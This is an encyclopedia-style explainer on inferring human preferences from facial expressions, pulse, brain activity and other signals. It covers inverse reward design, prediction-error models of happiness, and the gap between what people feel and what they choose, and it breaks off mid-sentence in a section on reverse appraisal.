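# Inferring human preferences from emotional and physiological signals

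## Rewards, preferences and nonverbal reactions

Inferring preferences from emotional and physiological signals is a machine learning problem in which a system estimates what a person wants from nonverbal signals such as facial expression, pulse, brain activity or gaze direction. It draws on the psychology of emotion and on reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to earn a high score. The approach is appealing because few people will stop what they are doing to grade a machine, but many react to it without extra effort.

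Suppose a household robot is clearing a table and picks up a half-full glass, and the person sitting there frowns. She may not have finished her drink. She could also be irritated by the noise of the motor, expect the robot to drop the glass, or be reading a letter and not have noticed the robot at all. The frown is consistent with all of these explanations. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists anger, irritation, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph among the states in which people pull their brows down. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and six common emotions. It concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose anger from a scowl.

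Even if the robot could rule out the letter and the motor as causes of the frown, it would still have to decide what to change. It might leave all glasses alone, leave alone only those with something in them, or wait until people get up. Each option assumes the person wants something different, and one frown is compatible with all of them.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a task like table-clearing using a few standard terms. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the dishes and the robot's arm are. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The learning system tries to maximize the total of these numbers over time, and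 the best policy is the one with the highest expected total.

In the simplest versions, the reward is a weighted sum of features. For example, the robot might earn 1 for each dirty plate it removes, lose 3 for each unfinished drink it takes away and lose 0.1 for each second of noise. A run that clears four plates and one unfinished drink in ten seconds scores 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The same run without the drink scores 3. If the weight on drinks were 0 instead of −3, taking the drink would not lower the score.

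A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or output above another. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, so it can represent a whole set of rankings and also how far apart the outcomes are. People reveal their rankings in different ways, which can give conflicting results. Someone may choose one thing, report liking another, and endorse a third on reflection. For example, a person who frowns when a robot reminds her to take her medicine may be glad of the reminder an hour later.

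Writing down the right reward weights by hand is hard because designers forget things. The alternative is to infer the reward function from what people do. The oldest form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many more kinds of behaviour as evidence. People reveal something about the intended reward when they push a robot's arm away, switch the robot off, or line up the shoes at the entrance before the robot arrives.

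### Explicit comparisons

The cleanest evidence comes from an explicit comparison, in which a person sees two outputs and says which is better. To learn from the answer, a system needs an assumption about how answers relate to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, the probability that the person picks A is

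P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the two exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the person picks A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, so only the difference between rewards can be inferred from comparisons, not their absolute level. To learn this difference, the formula is applied in reverse to people's choices. If people pick A in 73 of 100 trials, the estimated difference is about 1, and if they pick it in 95 of 100, it is about 3.

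A common extension multiplies each reward by a number β, often called the rationality coefficient, which sets how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100 percent. With the reward gap of 1 above, it rises from 73 percent at β = 1 to 95 percent at β = 3.

The assumed value of β affects how strongly a single mistake counts against the true reward function. If A is better by 1 and the person picks B by mistake, a system that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 27 percent. A system that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1 percent, and so comes close to rejecting the true reward function because of one error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of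 the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The researchers advise erring on the low side or, better, measuring β. They measured it by having people give feedback on reward functions that the experimenters already knew, so that any departure from the best answer showed up as noise. The estimate used twenty answers, five on each of four known reward functions.

Even deliberate choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A person who compares two unfinished courses of action has to guess how each would continue, and may guess wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models the person as scoring each option by the reward so far plus the value they expect from that point on. Under this model, two people who want the same goal but hold different beliefs about the environment give different answers. A system that doesn't separate beliefs from reward could mistake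 a false belief for an unusual preference. The paper's method represents the two separately, so it can recover the shared goal from either person's answers.

### The stated reward as evidence

A reward function is evidence of what its designer wants, but it can mislead. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works in tests on dirt and grass, then deploys the robot in a world that also contains lava. Her reward function doesn't give lava a sensible value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

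Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the reward function that the designer intended (the true reward) from the one that she wrote down (the stated or proxy reward). The central assumption concerns how designers work. They try out a reward function in a training environment, look at the behaviour, and keep the function if they like what they see. So a designer is likely to state a given reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour she truly values, in the environment where she tested it:

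P(stated reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward earned in the training environment by behaviour that follows the stated reward).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by the sum of the same expression over all the reward functions the designer could have stated turns it into a probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies this likelihood by a prior (how plausible each true reward was beforehand) to get a probability for each true reward given the stated one.

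Two candidates for Alice's true reward might agree about dirt, grass and targets, while one heavily penalizes lava and the other does not penalize it at all. There was no lava in training, so every possible path there earns the same under both candidates, and her stated reward is equally likely under each. The robot therefore keeps whatever it believed about lava before, and if it is cautious it will go around.

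Here β represents the designer's skill. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, it is a number of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the stated reward, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had given it β demonstrations of that behaviour. A more skilled designer corresponds to a larger number of imaginary demonstrations.

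The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass; the test maps had 5 percent lava. In the harder conditions the robot had no lava detector, only a list of 50 raw measurements per cell. The robot sampled reward functions that fitted the evidence and chose the path that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Both robots did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it could consider only linear reward functions, while the behaviour it had to explain came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.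 The paper acknowledges that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The model treats designers' errors as independent noise, which leaves out systematic bias, and it was not tested on human designers.

Some gaps in the evidence can be filled only by new evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who programs an assistant to buy flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to mention the second preference because the assistant never wrongly bought an overnight flight while she was testing it. The system cannot infer what she thinks of overnight flights from the reward she stated, so it asks her to choose between two reward functions that would lead the assistant to buy different flights, and learns from her answer. Inference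 from reactions has the same limit, because a record of someone's frowns cannot include a reaction to an event that has not happened.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, still distinguishes between a true reward that the agent does not know and a proxy that it optimises. But no published system appears to use emotional or physiological signals within inverse reward design proper. These signals fit the method poorly because its observation is a reward function that someone selected from among alternatives for the behaviour it would produce, and people do not select their pulse rate in this way.

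Jeon and colleagues come closest to linking inverse reward design with nonverbal reactions. In their scheme, a system can interpret almost any human behaviour as an approximately rational choice if it has the set of options the person had and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. When someone presses the off switch, the options were to press it or leave it alone, and pressing it translates into the robot stopping where it is. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a learner relative to what they expected of it, so in this scheme a punishment means that the expected behaviour would have been better than the actual behaviour, which may still have been quite good. One could try to read a frown the same way. But the scheme interprets choices, and although a person can suppress a frown or put one on, many reactions are not chosen. Jeon and colleagues themselves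 say that the scheme will not cover every type of feedback. The more general approach of inverse reward design still applies to reactions, which is to treat an observation as evidence about a hidden reward function and ask what produced the observation.

### An observation model for reactions

Implicit feedback is information about a system's performance that a person gives without intending to teach the system. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists gaze, facial expression, brain activity and skin response as examples. The study itself uses less emotional signals, namely the ingredients and steps a person chooses while making pizza with a robot. Methods that infer preferences from choices still work on these signals, because an action in a shared task is a choice, but interpreting a frown requires a different method.

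*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the problem. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward function belongs to the human and is hidden from the agent. The agent instead receives observations of the human, such as video frames, which need not line up with the agent's steps. An observation function gives the probability of each possible observation, given the trajectory so far and the human's reward function. The agent's goal is still to earn as much as possible under the hidden reward function.

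Cui and colleagues let the state include anything in the environment or the person that affects the reaction. It is useful to split this up and write the observation model as

P(signal | reward, events, context),

the assumed probability of each signal, given what the person wants, what happened, and everything else that bears on how they react. Bayes' rule turns it into a method of inference. After a signal, the probability of each candidate reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that signal if the candidate were true.

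Suppose, using invented numbers for the glass example, that the robot considers it equally likely that the person wants unfinished drinks left alone and that she does not care. If she minds, there is a 60 percent chance that she will frown when the robot takes the glass. If she does not care, the chance is 20 percent. A frown therefore raises the probability that she minds from 50 to 75 percent. No frown would lower it to 33 percent, so the absence of a reaction is also evidence. Now suppose she is frowning on and off at a crossword, which raises the two chances of a frown to 70 and 60 percent. A frown then raises the probability that she minds from 50 to only 54 percent. A robot that overlooks the crossword will still estimate 75 percent, which is far too high. If the robot is unsure whether she is doing a crossword and gives it even odds, its estimate should be 62 percent.

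The hard part is finding the two percentages. For explicit comparisons, Bradley-Terry gives a formula with at most one number to tune, but nobody has a comparable formula for frowns. A researcher has to assume the probabilities or estimate them from people whose wants are already known. Cui and colleagues estimated them, and made observers' wants known by paying them according to an agent's success. The probabilities can also change over time. The person's reward function stays fixed in the formal problem, but her reactions to the same event can change as she revises her picture of the task and the robot, so she may just sigh the third time the robot takes her glass.

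A shortcut is to skip the observation model and use the signal as the reward. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that used a decoded "happy" or "sad" directly as positive or negative reward. The paper's own method adds a measure of blood flow in the brain to the reward and to the agent's estimates of long-run value. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) adds feedback decoded from the brain's electrical activity to the task's own sparse reward. This can speed up learning, but it assumes that a reaction reflects the agent's performance, so anything else that moves the signal also counts as good or bad performance.

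### Valence, arousal and the instruments

The term "emotional signal" covers both valence and arousal, which are easy to confuse. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how strongly the body is activated, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, treats them as the two axes of a map on which a person always occupies some point. Calm and elation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while someone who is upset may be as activated as someone who is elated. *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt whether arousal is a fundamental dimension. The distinction is still hard to do without when describing signals, because a person's racing pulse as the robot carries a birthday cake across the room could accompany delight or dread.

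Russell adds a point that matters for the observation model: a person's position on the map has many causes at once, including hormones, the time of day, the strain of a week at work, and occasionally a single event that outweighs the rest. People can't observe these causes directly, so when they feel bad they attribute the feeling to something, sometimes wrongly. Asking the woman at the table why she frowned would therefore help, but her answer might be wrong.

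The instruments differ in what they detect and how quickly. Cui and colleagues found that facial reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it; the early reactions occurred because people anticipated the event. Cameras can miss spontaneous facial movements that last less than half a second. Electrodes over the muscles are more sensitive, and *Self-Relevance Appraisal Influences Facial Reactions to Emotional Body Expressions* describes the two usual sites, the muscle that pulls the corners of the mouth into a smile and the one that draws the brows together. The other speeds in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

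| Signal | Quantity measured | Device | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Visible movements of face and head | Camera | From about 3 seconds before an event to about 4 after |
| Facial muscle activity | Electrical activity of smile and frown muscles | Electrodes on the face (electromyography, EMG) | Under a second |
| Pulse | Heart rate and its variation | Chest electrodes or an optical sensor on the wrist or finger | Seconds |
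| Skin response | Electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweat | Electrodes on the fingers or palm | One to several seconds |
| Electrical brain activity | Voltage changes at the scalp | Electrode cap (electroencephalography, EEG) | Tenths of a second |
| Blood flow in the brain | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Light sensors on the head (functional near-infrared spectroscopy, fNIRS) | Several seconds |
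| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | Eye tracker | Tenths of a second |

The speed of a signal matters for credit assignment, the task of working out which event or action a reaction refers to. In the 6.4 seconds of the facial window above, a robot that acts once a second makes six moves, and any of them might have caused the reaction. A faster signal leaves fewer actions to choose between, though even a quick reaction may be to something unrelated to the robot, such as a ringing telephone.

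Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative per minute than explicit teaching, and harder to interpret. For every signal in the table, how much less informative it is depends on what affects it besides preference. A frown also depends on what the person expected, what she believes the robot is about to do, who else is in the room and how she slept. If those things make a frown just as likely when she likes what the robot did as when she dislikes it, the two percentages in the calculation are equal, and the frown doesn't change the robot's estimate.

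## What a good or bad feeling measures

The simplest way to learn from a reaction is to assume that people feel better about outcomes they prefer. Under this assumption, if the woman at the table feels better when the robot takes the plates than when it takes the glasses, taking the plates should get the higher reward. But even if the robot knew exactly how good she felt, it would still get some of her preferences wrong, because feelings depend on what people expected as well as what they got, and people sometimes choose what they know will feel worse.

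Psychologists can come close to this ideal case by controlling what happens to people and asking them many times an hour how happy they are.

### Happiness and surprise

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Someone who expects a bonus of 500 dollars and gets 300 has a prediction error of −200, although she is 300 dollars richer. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether happiness depends on the reward received or on the prediction error. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In one trial, the choice was between nothing and a gamble that would either win 65 pence or lose 36. Every two or three trials, the participants moved a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy"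 to show how they felt at that moment.

By the end, the average participant had £28.51. Average happiness had fallen from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. A system that measured reward by happiness would have assigned no value to the extra £8.51.

Happiness did move a good deal from one rating to the next, and Rutledge and colleagues found that an equation with four ingredients could follow it:

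Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 × Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w2 × Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w3 × Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j).

Each sum runs over the trials j from the first to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took the sure amount. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if she gambled, here the average of its two outcomes. RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's result minus its expected value. On any trial, the terms for the option she turned down are zero. The constant w0 is her baseline happiness, and the other three weights describe how strongly each kind of event affects her happiness. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. Its average was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8 percent, of the effect of a pound won just now.

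All three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. The equation accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. This matters for a learning system because the same prize can make people more or less happy. Winning £0 makes people happier if they could have lost £2, and less happy if they could have won £2.

Rutledge and colleagues showed in a further experiment that expectations affect happiness twice. The 21 participants learned the results of only about half their gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average made them happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, a higher expectation made them less happy with the same result. When happiness is measured therefore matters. A robot that announces dessert may detect pleasure at the announcement and later disappointment at the dessert,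 both caused by the same high hopes.

Reading the brain directly would have the same problem. Rutledge and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a deep region that responds to rewards, predicted the next happiness rating. When a result appeared, that activity was higher for larger rewards and lower for larger expected values, as happiness ratings were.

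The finding has held up fairly well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the task as a smartphone game for points, in which 18,420 unpaid players each made 30 choices and gave 12 ratings. When they split the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and prediction errors outweighed expected values in all but one. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent replication with 50 people, with the main criteria for success registered in advance. The equation accounted for 54 percent of the variation, with the weights in the same order, but Vanhasbroeck and colleagues could not confirm that it was the best equation available. A version with an extra term for the best result the person could have had did slightly better overall, and for 20 percent of participants the best model included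 only rewards, not expectations. They also note that the equation applies to choices between a sure thing and a gamble, and that choices in ordinary life may not include a sure thing.

### When feelings rank outcomes the wrong way round

Suppose someone expects 9 euros and receives 5. Later she expects 1 euro and receives 3. Her prediction errors are −4 and +2, so she is disappointed by the 5 euros and pleased by the 3. A learner that treats her feelings as reward will infer that she prefers 3 euros to 5.

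The equation has a term that pulls the other way, since she enjoyed looking forward to the 9 euros. It is not strong enough. On a happiness scale from 0 to 1, the average baseline in the replication was 0.60, and the average weights were 0.06 per euro of expected value and 0.15 per euro of prediction error. The replication used much smaller prizes, so the result is only an illustration, but if we ignore earlier trials her happiness would be

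after receiving 5 euros: 0.60 + 0.06 × 9 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.54,

after receiving 3 euros: 0.60 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.96.

A learner can correct the ranking if it has her expectation for each occasion. It works out the prediction error from her happiness and adds it to the expectation, which gives 9 − 4 = 5 and 1 + 2 = 3. But it needs a good estimate of the expectation, because with these weights each euro of error in that estimate shifts the estimated reward by 60 cents. If the learner uses an expectation of 5 euros for the first occasion instead of the true 9, it will put the reward at 2.60 euros and again rank the 3-euro reward above the 5-euro one.

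People don't usually tell a household robot what they expect. The robot may be able to estimate a person's expectations from what it promised her and how it did the job last week, and some methods infer a person's beliefs and desires jointly from her reactions. Without such an estimate, the robot will draw wrong conclusions about what people want. A person who has watched it break two plates may smile when it puts the third in the wrong cupboard, while a person used to flawless service may frown at a short delay. Explicit comparisons are less prone to this error, because a person asked whether she would like 3 euros or 5 will say 5, whatever she was expecting.

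The repair works for gambles because the feeling still reflects the size of the prize as well as the expectation. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) describes a task in which the feeling barely reflected the size of the prize. Its 75 participants bet on races between two cars. Before each race they saw how many points each car would pay if it won. These amounts were random and unrelated to which car was faster, so participants had to learn which was faster from the results. In one session the better car won 80 percent of the time throughout, and in another the two cars switched between being the better and the worse one every 20 races.

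A person can be surprised in two ways in this task. The reward prediction error is the difference between the points she won and the points she expected. The probability prediction error is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus her estimate of her chance of winning, regardless of the points. If she thought her car had an 80 percent chance, a win gives a probability prediction error of 0.2, whether it pays 10 points or 50.

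People gave the odds and the points roughly equal weight when choosing. When the car less likely to win offered enough points to be the better bet, they picked it more often than not. Their happiness, however, followed the odds. In the stable session, a model with probability prediction errors accounted for 50 percent of the variation in happiness, against 38 percent for a model with reward prediction errors. In the session with swaps, the two models accounted for 44 and 39 percent. Adding the estimated chance of winning to the probability errors raised the share to around 60 percent in both sessions, but a much cruder model that recorded only whether each race was won or lost did about as well. The evidence that prize size matters little to happiness is therefore stronger than the evidence that happiness depends on this particular measure of surprise. In the stable session, average happiness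 was 64 after a win and 35 after a loss, and the number of points at stake made little difference.

This is a worse problem for a learner than the case of the 5 euros and the 3. The participants' bets showed that they preferred more points to fewer, but their happiness would hardly show it. Knowing their expectations wouldn't help either. If the learner adds the estimated chance of winning back to the probability prediction error, it gets 1 or 0, so it can work out whether the car won but not how many points that earned.

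Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness follows whatever is useful for learning about the environment. The points were on the screen before every race and did not help people learn which car to back next. Blain and Rutledge expect happiness to follow the size of rewards too when people have to learn those sizes. In a different learning task, *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (2021) found that happiness followed the recent history of rewards, although that history accounted for only 26 percent of the variation. A system that uses one formula for happiness in every task is therefore likely to misread people in some of them.

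### Other people and earlier events

Happiness also depends on what other people get. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) had 47 people play gambles alongside a partner. On some trials both players faced the same gamble but each got a separate result, so one could win while the other lost. People were less happy when the results were unequal, whether they came out behind or ahead. When the researchers added terms to the equation for coming out behind ("envy") and ahead ("guilt"), the share of variation in happiness it explained rose from 39 to 44 percent.

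The participants also played a game in which they could privately give part of a sum of money to another player, who would never learn of it. Those who were happier when their partner won gave away 30 percent on average, and those who were happier when their partner lost gave 10 percent. So at least part of the reaction to a partner's result reflects something that people care about and will pay for. A system that subtracted the effect of the partner's result to find out what a person thinks of her own prize would remove that preference too.

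How people feel about an outcome also depends on whether they were responsible for it. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 84 people in all, in which a bad result for a partner lowered people's happiness more if they had chosen the gamble themselves than if the partner had chosen it, even though the partner lost the same amount either way. A host whose guest dislikes the wine would presumably look unhappier if she had picked the bottle than if the robot had, but the robot should not infer that she cares more about the guest's evening when she picks the wine herself.

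Earlier events can affect a reaction in two ways. First, some of the happiness from the last few trials remains at the next rating. The forgetting factor describes this effect, so a learner can estimate the remaining happiness and subtract it. Second, mood changes how good the next reward seems, as *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes. In one experiment the paper reviews, people played a set of slot machines, won or lost 7 dollars on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid out about as often as the first. In participants who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, a win on the wheel increased happiness and strengthened the striatum's response to later rewards from the machines.

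When these people later chose between machines from the two sets, the winners preferred the machines they had played after the wheel, in a good mood, while the losers preferred the ones they had played before it. Mood can thus distort explicit comparisons too, if people formed their opinion of an option while feeling unusually good or bad. For example, someone who gets a promotion on the day their robot starts work may go on rating the robot more highly because of it.

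Eldar and colleagues think this bias helps the person who has it. When an animal finds more fruit than it expected on several trees in a row, fruit is probably becoming more plentiful everywhere. The surprises improve its mood, and the good mood makes each further fruit seem more rewarding, so the animal more quickly raises its expectations of the trees it visits. If that is right, a mood reflects how things in general have been changing, and is poor evidence about the particular thing the robot has just done.

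### Liking, wanting and choosing

The problems so far arise because a feeling reflects other things besides the value of an outcome. A learner that knew enough about a person's expectations, company and recent events might separate that value from the rest, at least where it affected the feeling. But even that learner would face another problem, because the outcome a person enjoys more may not be the one she wants or would choose.

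Economists once used "utility" for pleasure and pain, and now mostly use it for whatever people's choices reveal. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the older notion experienced utility and the newer one decision utility. They illustrate the difference with a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he has no preference between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utilities.

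In this case the reaction is better evidence than the choice. A robot that saw the patient gasp would know something about the toasters that the patient doesn't, and it should hide the faulty one. Kahneman and colleagues list physiological measures and subtle facial expressions among the ways to measure what they call instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels. So there is good reason to treat nonverbal signals as measurements of instant utility. That leaves the question of how instant utility relates to preference.

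Neuroscience offers one reason to expect a gap. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine stop seeking food and can starve with food in front of them. But when sugar water is put in their mouths, they lick their lips much as healthy rats do. An observer could infer from the lip-licking what the rats like, but not whether they would cross the cage to get it. Addiction can show the opposite pattern, in which a person craves a drug she no longer much enjoys. Liking and wanting may be less separate in people. Blain and Rutledge mention an earlier experiment in which a drug that raises dopamine made small wins feel about as good as large ones, which looks like an effect on liking.

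The gap that matters most here is between what people expect to enjoy and what they choose when they think about it, since a craving isn't a considered choice either. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) measured this gap in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 respondents: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. The researchers described pairs of options, such as a job that pays 80,000 dollars and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, and one that pays 140,000 dollars and allows six. They asked respondents which option would make them happier and which they would choose. On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time.

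The disagreements were mostly in one direction, as some of the students' answers show. The percentages exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Option A or option B | Happiness and choice agree | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| More sociable or more selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
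| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Because these disagreements lean in one direction, a learner could not average them out over many people or questions, as it could if they were slips of attention. More data would only make it more confident in the wrong answer for the minority whose choices and predicted happiness disagree. Students' choices and predicted happiness agreed least often in the scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues had modelled on important decisions in students' own lives.

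The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped predict choice beyond the student's own happiness, but only a little when all the scenarios were pooled. Happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, and all twelve aspects together for 41 percent. The survey therefore gives some support for learning preferences from feelings, since nothing else the researchers measured predicted choice nearly as well.

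That result is less reassuring than it seems, though, because the choices were hypothetical and the respondents were predicting their feelings, which nobody measured. Most of the questions were about life as a whole or a typical week, while a camera or a pulse sensor records the next few seconds. In the Denver sample, answers about life satisfaction disagreed with choices 11 percent of the time, and answers to two questions about happiness disagreed 17 percent of the time. This suggests that answers match choices more closely when the question calls for a more overall judgement. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a theory by Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin that would link the gap between choice and happiness to prediction errors. According to the theory, people give more weight to how much they get when they choose, and more weight to how it compares with a reference point when they judge their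 happiness.

### Criticism and painful treatment

Two cases show how feeling and preference come apart over a few minutes, which is the timescale on which a system would be learning.

Suppose a student asks a writing assistant what it thinks of her essay, and the argument on the second page doesn't work. She wants a good essay more than she wants to feel good, but criticism will still feel worse than praise, especially if she expected praise. A learner that corrects for her expectations will accurately infer that she has had bad news about her essay. But the essay was already flawed before the assistant commented, and her disappointment is a reaction to that flaw. The assistant needs to know whether she is glad it told her. If the learner treats her disappointment as the answer, it assigns credit wrongly, even though the remark caused the feeling and came right before it.

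When a patient winces as a physiotherapist bends her knee, her pain is a response to the treatment itself, and it is bad for her. She accepts it because she wants to walk without a stick in the spring. The wince doesn't show whether the treatment will help her do that, so a robot that judged the whole treatment by the wince would stop something she wants to continue.

Kahneman and colleagues discuss a medical experiment in which it is not obvious what the patient prefers. In a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, doctors left the tube in place for about an extra minute for half of them. That minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. A moment-by-moment record would count it as additional discomfort, yet patients who had the longer procedure rated theirs better afterwards than the other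 patients did. People tend to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. In an earlier study of colonoscopies, the correlation between the procedure's duration and patients' overall rating was only 0.03. When people choose which episode to repeat, they generally pick the one they remember as better.

So a system that watched these patients' faces would probably favour the shorter examination, while one that asked them afterwards would favour the longer. Kahneman and colleagues add that people all agree that duration matters once someone points it out. In this case, people's judgment on reflection seems to support the moment-by-moment record over the patient's own report.

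### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter to how well someone's life goes, so they can treat the toasters and the colonoscopies as the typical cases. On this view, a person who chooses what feels worse has made a mistake, and a machine that learned from her feelings would serve her better than one that learned from her choices. There is evidence that people make such mistakes. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people misjudge how they will feel because they underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Measuring experience directly might avoid these errors. Benjamin and colleagues cite other researchers who think people give too little weight to their future feelings when making choices.

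A hedonist can easily account for the painful treatment by saying that months of comfortable walking outweigh some minutes of pain, and that the robot should add up the feelings over the whole period. This is reasonable, but it gives up the assumption that this section began with. The sum includes feelings that have not happened yet, so the robot would have to predict them, and if it relied on the wince alone, it might wrongly conclude that the treatment was bad for the patient.

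Honest criticism of a student's essay is harder for the hedonist to explain. If the student will enjoy the better essay, the criticism is comparable to the treatment of the knee. But suppose she has already handed the essay in, will never be happier for knowing about the flaw, and wants to know anyway. The hedonist has to say that this wish is a mistake. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point by imagining a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked. If only feelings mattered, there would be no reason to refuse to be plugged in for life, yet many people think they would refuse.

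Poor forecasting cannot explain the survey results either, because Benjamin and colleagues compared people's choices with their own predictions of their happiness, whether or not those predictions were accurate. Some students chose the practical career even though they expected to be happier following their interest. They had not overlooked their happiness, since the survey had just asked them about it. They might have given it too little weight, but measuring feelings cannot establish that, because it is a claim about what is worth having. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin likewise say that their theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility the relevant standard. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*, Kahneman eventually gave up on happiness, and choices like these may not be mistakes.

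Even someone who accepts hedonism should hesitate to use momentary feelings as a reward, because those feelings depend on expectations. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of a flight that is an hour late. If the airline first announces a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, their equation predicts that the average passenger will end up feeling better, on balance, than if nothing had happened. Suppose the other possibility is leaving on time, so that passengers expect to lose three hours but lose only one. If we use the weights from the replication and treat an hour as a euro, the bad expectation lowers their happiness by 3 × 0.06 = 0.18 and the pleasant surprise raises it by 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, a net gain of 0.12. Without the announcement, the same one-hour delay is a bad surprise and lowers their happiness by 0.15.

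## Inferring what someone wanted from how they react

An airline passenger who feared a six-hour delay may smile when her flight leaves only one hour late, even though she dislikes delays. An observer who explains the smile as relief is inferring both what she expected and what she wanted. A learning system could do the same by looking for the combination of wants and expectations that best explains her reaction to the delay.

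### Appraisal theory and its reversal

The approach is based on appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions come from how people evaluate, or appraise, events. An appraisal covers whether the event helps or hinders what the person wants, how likely it seemed, who caused it and whether they could have influenced it. A motorist who finds a parking ticket on her car will probably feel angry if she blames the warden and regretful if she blames herself, although the fine is the same.

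Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review research on how ordinary people reason about each other's emotions. People can reason forwards from an event to an emotion. If Bob knows that Sally wants a promotion and hears that she got a glowing performance review, he will predict that she is happy, and also surprised if he thinks she did not see it coming. Reverse appraisal goes from the emotion back to the wants and beliefs. Someone who receives a gift and looks happy and surprised probably wanted it and did not expect it. In symbols,

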